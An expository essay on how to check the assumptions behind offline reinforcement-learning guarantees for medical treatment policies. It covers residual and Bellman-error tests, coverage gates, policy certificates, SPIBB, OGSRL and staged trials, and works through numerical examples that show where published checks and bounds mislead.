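The test uses episodes collected under a random or otherwise varied policy. The analyst sets some aside and fits the usual backward regressions to the rest, one for each decision. The *residual* is the difference between the fitted value and its regression target on the held-out episodes. The features pass if the mean squared residual is at most ε² at every decision, where ε is the error the user will tolerate. Steier takes large residuals at every decision as a sign that realisability fails, and residuals that are small at the last decisions but large at the first as a sign that completeness fails.

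A residual combines the features' error with the randomness of what happens to patients. Suppose there is one decision, after which half the patients survive by chance. The right prediction is 0.5 for everyone. It misses every actual outcome by 0.5, so the mean squared residual is 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.15, as in Steier's worked example, the threshold is 0.15² = 0.0225, so even perfect features give a mean squared residual about 11 times the threshold.

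The table applies the test to the earlier dose example, where the true harm is x²/100 and the records cover doses 0 to 4.

| Feature | Scatter in measured harm | Mean squared residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (right) | none | 0 | pass |
| x (wrong) | none | 0.0004 | pass |
| x² (right) | 0.2 | 0.0400 | fail |
| x (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.0404 | fail |

When the measurements are exact, the wrong feature passes the residual check on held-out patients, even though its fitted line understates the harm at dose 15 by 1.75. None of those patients received that dose, so the error doesn't appear in any residual.

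The pattern of the residuals can also be misleading. A full table for the two-state patient satisfies completeness exactly, yet for patients at low pressure who get the large dose, the mean squared residual rises from 0 at the sixth decision to 0.16 at the fifth and 0.19 at the fourth. It rises because more of the future is still uncertain at earlier decisions, but by Steier's reading it would count against the features.

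Even without noise, the threshold is lenient for long treatments, because errors of 0.15 at each of 18 decisions can add up to 2.7 when the largest possible reward is 1. The test also covers only the functions that the regressions produced, whereas completeness concerns the backup of every function in the class.

### Why one outcome per patient is not enough

With a single decision, an analyst could still compare the two features in the table, because the scatter adds the same 0.04 to both. With several decisions, the noise depends on the values under test. The *Bellman error* is the difference between a value function and its own backup. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write the relation,

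mean squared residual = mean squared Bellman error + average variance of the target

The target includes the estimated value of the next state, so a function that gives the possible next states similar values has a smaller variance term.

Suppose all patients are alike at noon, and by evening a random half have improved and the rest have deteriorated. All who improved survive, and the rest die. The true values are 0.5 at noon, 1 after improvement and 0 after deterioration, and their squared residuals are 0.25 at noon and 0 in the evening. The false values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 have squared residuals of 0.0625 at both times, which is half the total for the true values. An analyst who picks the values with the smaller total will pick the false ones, however many patients the records contain.

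An unbiased estimate would need two independent outcomes from the same state and dose. At noon, the true values leave a residual of +0.5 or −0.5, and the product of two patients' residuals averages zero, the correct answer. A simulator can supply the second outcome by restarting from the same state, but a hospital can't restart a patient, and hardly any two patients share all their readings. Theorists call this the *double-sampling problem*.

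Even an exact measurement of the Bellman error would not show whether the values are right. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors in the values cancel between one step and the next when they have the same sign. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 100 to every correct value produces a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. Adding or subtracting 1 at random also produces an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although those values are a hundred times more accurate.

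The other reason is missing data. Suppose the records show patients moving from state A to state B, but nobody in B received the dose that the policy would give there. A learner can assign that dose any value and adjust the value of A to match. The Bellman error is then zero on every record, while the value of A can be wrong by any amount. In experiments on standard simulated tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a method to minimise the squared Bellman error directly. It reached a lower Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation but estimated the policy's value less accurately, even with a million records from the policy itself. Data from another policy widened the gap.

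### Tournaments between value functions

Squaring causes the bias, so newer methods avoid it. They multiply each residual by a test function of the state and dose, then average the products. The noise cancels in the average, and for the true values the result tends to zero whatever the test function is. In the noon example, the test function can be the difference between the two candidates, which is 0 at noon, +0.25 after improvement and −0.25 after deterioration. The true values give an average of zero because the test function is zero at noon and the residuals are zero in the evening. The false values leave residuals of −0.25 after improvement and +0.25 after deterioration, so both products are −0.0625. Their average is therefore not zero, and the method rejects them.

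*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes LSTD-Tournament, which uses the candidate value functions as test functions. (Pai Liu is not the Liu of the results on pessimism.) The method picks the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero. The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that a matrix computed for each pair of candidates is invertible, which is another form of coverage condition. The bound can get looser when two candidates are nearly alike.

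The method of van der Laan and colleagues uses differences between candidates, as in the noon example, and subtracts a penalty because all the candidates may be wrong. Its guarantee compares the selected candidate with the best one available, and it still holds when some candidates are nearly identical. The basic version requires a condition called coercivity, which rules out value errors that barely affect the recorded residuals. A weighted version drops this condition, but the analyst must estimate how often the target policy would produce each recorded state and dose. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the basic version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, and on a second benchmark the two were about equally accurate.

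These methods solve much of the problem of comparing candidates, but a hospital also needs to know whether the selected candidate is good enough. If every candidate is linear, the selected one will be linear too, even if it fits poorly. A tournament also doesn't provide the misspecification error ζ. Algorithms that adapt to an unknown ζ still have bounds that depend on it, so nobody can evaluate those bounds without knowing ζ.

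### The coverage gate

For each decision, the analyst simulates the learned policy in a model fitted to the records and trains a classifier to distinguish simulated state-dose pairs from recorded ones. The classifier's output gives each record a weight, which estimates how much more often the policy would produce that pair than the doctors did. The analyst caps these weights and uses them to compute the effective sample size. The analyst can also compute each record's *leverage*, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, which is the quantity under the square root in LSVI-UCB's bonus. Leverage is close to 1 when hardly any other record resembles the one being measured.

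Steier illustrates the gate with a program that moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 30 steps.

| Measure | Required | 5,000 random episodes | After 200 more episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effective sample size | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The gate first returns "Abstain" and then "Pass". The 200 extra episodes come from running the learned policy with random deviations. On a hospital ward, collecting them would mean treating 200 patients with a policy that had just failed the check.

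The figures appear to be illustrative, since Steier's survey introduces no data or code. One of them, a 95th-percentile leverage of 0.81, is very unlikely to have come from a real run. With one feature for each combination of square and move, a record's leverage exceeds 0.5 only if no other record at that step shares its combination. For the 95th percentile to be 0.81, at least 250 of the 5,000 records would have to be unique in this way. With 100 squares, four moves and random choices, the expected number of such records is at most about 147.

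A more serious problem is that weights exist only for pairs in the records. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors treated half of the 800 mild cases and all of the 200 severe ones. Under a policy of never treating anyone, the 400 untreated mild cases have a weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 400, the 99th percentile of the weights is 2, and with a feature for each combination of severity and treatment no leverage exceeds 0.005. The policy passes on all three measures, although it would raise the death rate from 11.6 to 21.6 per cent. The average weight would expose the gap, because it is 0.8 when it should be 1, but the gate does not check it.

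Capping the weights also hides thin coverage. Suppose that among 10,000 records, one has a weight of 5,000, another 5,000 have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. A single patient represents half of what the policy would do, and the effective sample size is 4. Capping the weights at 30 raises that to about 4,300. A cap of 30 or less also guarantees that the weights meet the gate's limit of 30.

The fitted model adds another risk. If it wrongly predicts that untreated patients recover, the simulated patients soon look healthy and resemble the many healthy patients on record. Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults and lists proper confidence intervals for such measures as an open problem. A failed gate is still a useful warning, because an effective sample size of 74 is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a pass deserves much less weight.

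### Certificates

A *policy certificate* is a number U, computed from the data so far, such that with probability at least 1 − δ the current policy's value is within U of the best. Steier credits Christoph Dann and colleagues with introducing certificates in 2019 and showing how to compute them for finite tables. A certificate improves on an ordinary bound in that it applies to the current policy and can be small when the observed problem is easy.

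U is an upper limit on the best policy's value minus a lower limit on the current policy's value. Both limits come from a theorem's confidence intervals, so they are guaranteed only under its assumptions. In the dose example, the interval narrows around the wrong line as more patients are added. A certificate built on that line would shrink towards zero while the true loss stayed the same.

Even the upper limit is hard to obtain from records alone. If doctors never gave the large dose to some group of patients, the records can't rule out that it would save all of them, and a valid certificate must allow for this. Comparison with current practice is easier, because the records include patients' outcomes under that practice.

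In the gridworld, the certificate is 0.12 of the largest possible reward, below the tolerance of 0.15, so the policy passes. Steier doesn't explain the calculation. The best worst-case bound for a table of this size would need about 830,000 episodes to reach 0.12, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the example has 5,200. A certificate can be far smaller than that bound if the result of each move is nearly certain, but a patient's response to a drug is seldom that predictable.

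All of these safeguards fail when the records omit relevant information. In the example with unrecorded frailty, the features and the coverage both look fine, and a certificate for the harmful small-dose policy would shrink towards zero as more records were collected.

### Keeping to past practice where data are thin

When the assumptions fail or nobody can check them, a hospital can aim for a policy that does no worse than the one in use, instead of the best policy. This goal is called *safe policy improvement*. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes proposed a simple method for it, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). The user chooses a minimum count N. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in some state, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old one in that state. It can redistribute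 the remaining probability among the actions recorded there at least N times.

Suppose that in one state doctors give no drug to 30 per cent of patients, a small dose to 68 per cent and a large dose to 2 per cent, with recovery rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If only the large dose appears fewer than N times in the data, SPIBB keeps it at 2 per cent and gives everyone else the small dose. The overall recovery rate rises from 0.446 to 0.506. Giving everyone the large dose would raise it to 0.8, but SPIBB does not allow that because there is too little data on the large dose.

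SPIBB gives the large dose as often as the doctors did, but it picks patients at random within the state, whereas the doctors may have picked the 2 per cent who most needed it. A hospital could avoid this by leaving the decision to the doctor in states where SPIBB copies the doctors' rates.

The guarantee also needs a very large N. Its estimation error term is on the order of the largest possible value times the effective horizon times √(S/N), where S is the number of states. With 750 states, an effective horizon of 18 and a reward of 1 for survival, keeping this term to five percentage points takes an N of about 97 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hospitals' counts are too small for the guarantee to be useful, but SPIBB is still a sensible precaution.

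### Restricting where the policy can go

A sequence of doses that are each familiar from the records can still lead a patient into a condition that is not. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore restrict states as well as actions in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. Their method, OGSRL, trains a "guardian" that classifies each combination of state and dose as inside or outside the region the records cover. The learner must find a policy that rarely leaves this region in simulation. Separate constraints discourage low blood oxygen and low urine output.

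On 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, a policy learned in the simulator matched 55 per cent of the doctors' doses with the guardian and almost none without it. Yan and colleagues also report an estimated mortality of 1.4 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent under the doctors. No hospital treated patients this way, and the estimate comes from simulating patients with a nearest-neighbour model. The policy learned in the same kind of model, so it may have exploited the model's errors.

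The theorem behind the method has demanding assumptions of its own. It requires the states and doses to have a smooth probability density that stays above some minimum throughout the covered region. But the 13 features of the state include gender, readmission and mechanical ventilation, which are yes-or-no facts and have no smooth density. Its error term is

b^ζ + √(log(1/δ) / (N·b^(2n+m)))

where N is the number of records, b is the width over which the method averages similar records, n = 13 is the number of features, m = 2 is the number of drugs and ζ here is a smoothness exponent of at most 1. The exponent 2n + m is therefore 28. The cohort supplies at most about 378,000 records. With every variable scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.05, no choice of b brings this term below 0.86. The theorem then multiplies it by roughly the number of decisions, which makes the bound vacuous unless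 an unstated constant happens to be very small.

The guarantee that the policy stays in the covered region looks too strong. With a margin of one percentage point in the guardian's calibration and δ = 0.05, the published formula requires only 13 records to map a region in 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such counts, would require about 15,000, because it squares the margin, whereas the published formula squares the number of records.

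Staying close to the records does not make a policy safe either. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors from dying patients, so that action lies well inside the covered region, and a guardian would allow the policy to repeat it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction may also rule out treatments that are better than anything doctors have tried.

### Intervals and abstention

An analyst can instead report a range of values that the data allow. Alif and colleagues, for example, computed lower and upper limits for ICU-Sepsis, and high-confidence evaluation gives a lower limit for a single policy. A range can also allow for unrecorded causes. In the frailty example, half the patients received the small dose and 74 per cent of them recovered. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the other half would have responded, the recovery rate from giving everyone the small dose could be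 anywhere between 37 and 87 per cent. That range includes both the true figure of 50 per cent and the doctors' 73 per cent, so the analyst cannot tell from the records which policy is better. Steier recommends sensitivity analysis, which narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded causes can act. Someone with medical knowledge has to justify that limit.

For cases where nobody can verify the features, Steier suggests *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which hold for a random mixture of policies without requiring realisability or completeness. The margin of error grows as the mixture differs more from one that the user fixed before seeing the data. However, the bounds use importance-weighted outcomes, so large weights also widen the margin. With 3,855 patients and weights of up to 55.5, as in the earlier evaluation example, the simplest form has a margin of about 1.09 even if the two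 mixtures are identical, which is wider than the full range of survival, from 0 to 1.

If the interval is too wide, the analyst can decline to recommend the policy. Steier proposes a rule based on an estimate of the concentrability coefficient C. If C is below 30, the analyst uses pessimistic learning. Between 30 and 100, the policy also needs off-policy evaluation before deployment. Above 100, the analyst either reports intervals and abstains, or moves the policy closer to current practice.

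Abstaining can cause harm that nobody observes. Suppose the policy rejected earlier because its lower bound was only 46 per cent has a true survival rate of 89 per cent. If 79 per cent survive under current practice, keeping that practice leads to ten avoidable deaths per hundred patients.

### Randomised data and staged trials

Randomisation can fix both poor coverage and confounding. In the frailty example, a million records make the wrong dose look better, but a trial with about 40 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the large dose is better. Randomisation is acceptable only where doctors are unsure which treatment is better, and here the records would have made them confident in the wrong dose.

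Jiang and Xie note that operators of systems with a single decision often add a little random choice so that their logs remain useful for evaluation. This is harder with longer treatments, because choosing between two doses at random at all 18 decisions would bring back weights of 262,144. Randomising one decision per stay keeps the weight at 2, but the trial then evaluates only that decision. Weights also stay small when the new policy differs slightly from current practice at every step. If it never raises the probability of a dose by more than a factor of 1 + 1/18, no weight exceeds 2.65 after 18 decisions.

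Staged testing, as with the Shanghai insulin system, limits how many people a bad policy can affect. Early stages can catch gross errors but not rare harm. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 patients with no such event. Comparing the policy with current practice then requires a control group, and monitoring has to continue after the trial because patients and treatments change.

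### What to state before citing a bound

Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of such studies to ask three questions: whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many of the records bear on the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. Steier wants authors to publish their assumptions together with diagnostics for coverage and features. A paper that cites a bound, or a safety case (the document that argues a system is safe enough to use), should state at least the following:

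- **Conditions.** The theorem's exact assumptions, and whether each one holds by design, has evidence behind it or is a guess.
- **The number.** The bound in the units of the outcome, with its constants, beside the largest possible loss and the number of patients available.
- **Feature error.** The largest error at which the bound would still be useful, and evidence from outside the training records that the real error is smaller.
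- **Coverage.** The share of the policy's decisions with few or no precedents, the weights before any capping, and how ill the most heavily weighted patients were.
- **Records.** How the authors built states, doses and rewards from time-stamped data, and what doctors knew that the database lacks.
- **Comparison.** Whether the bound refers to the best policy, to current practice or to a penalised objective, and what happens to patients if a check fails.
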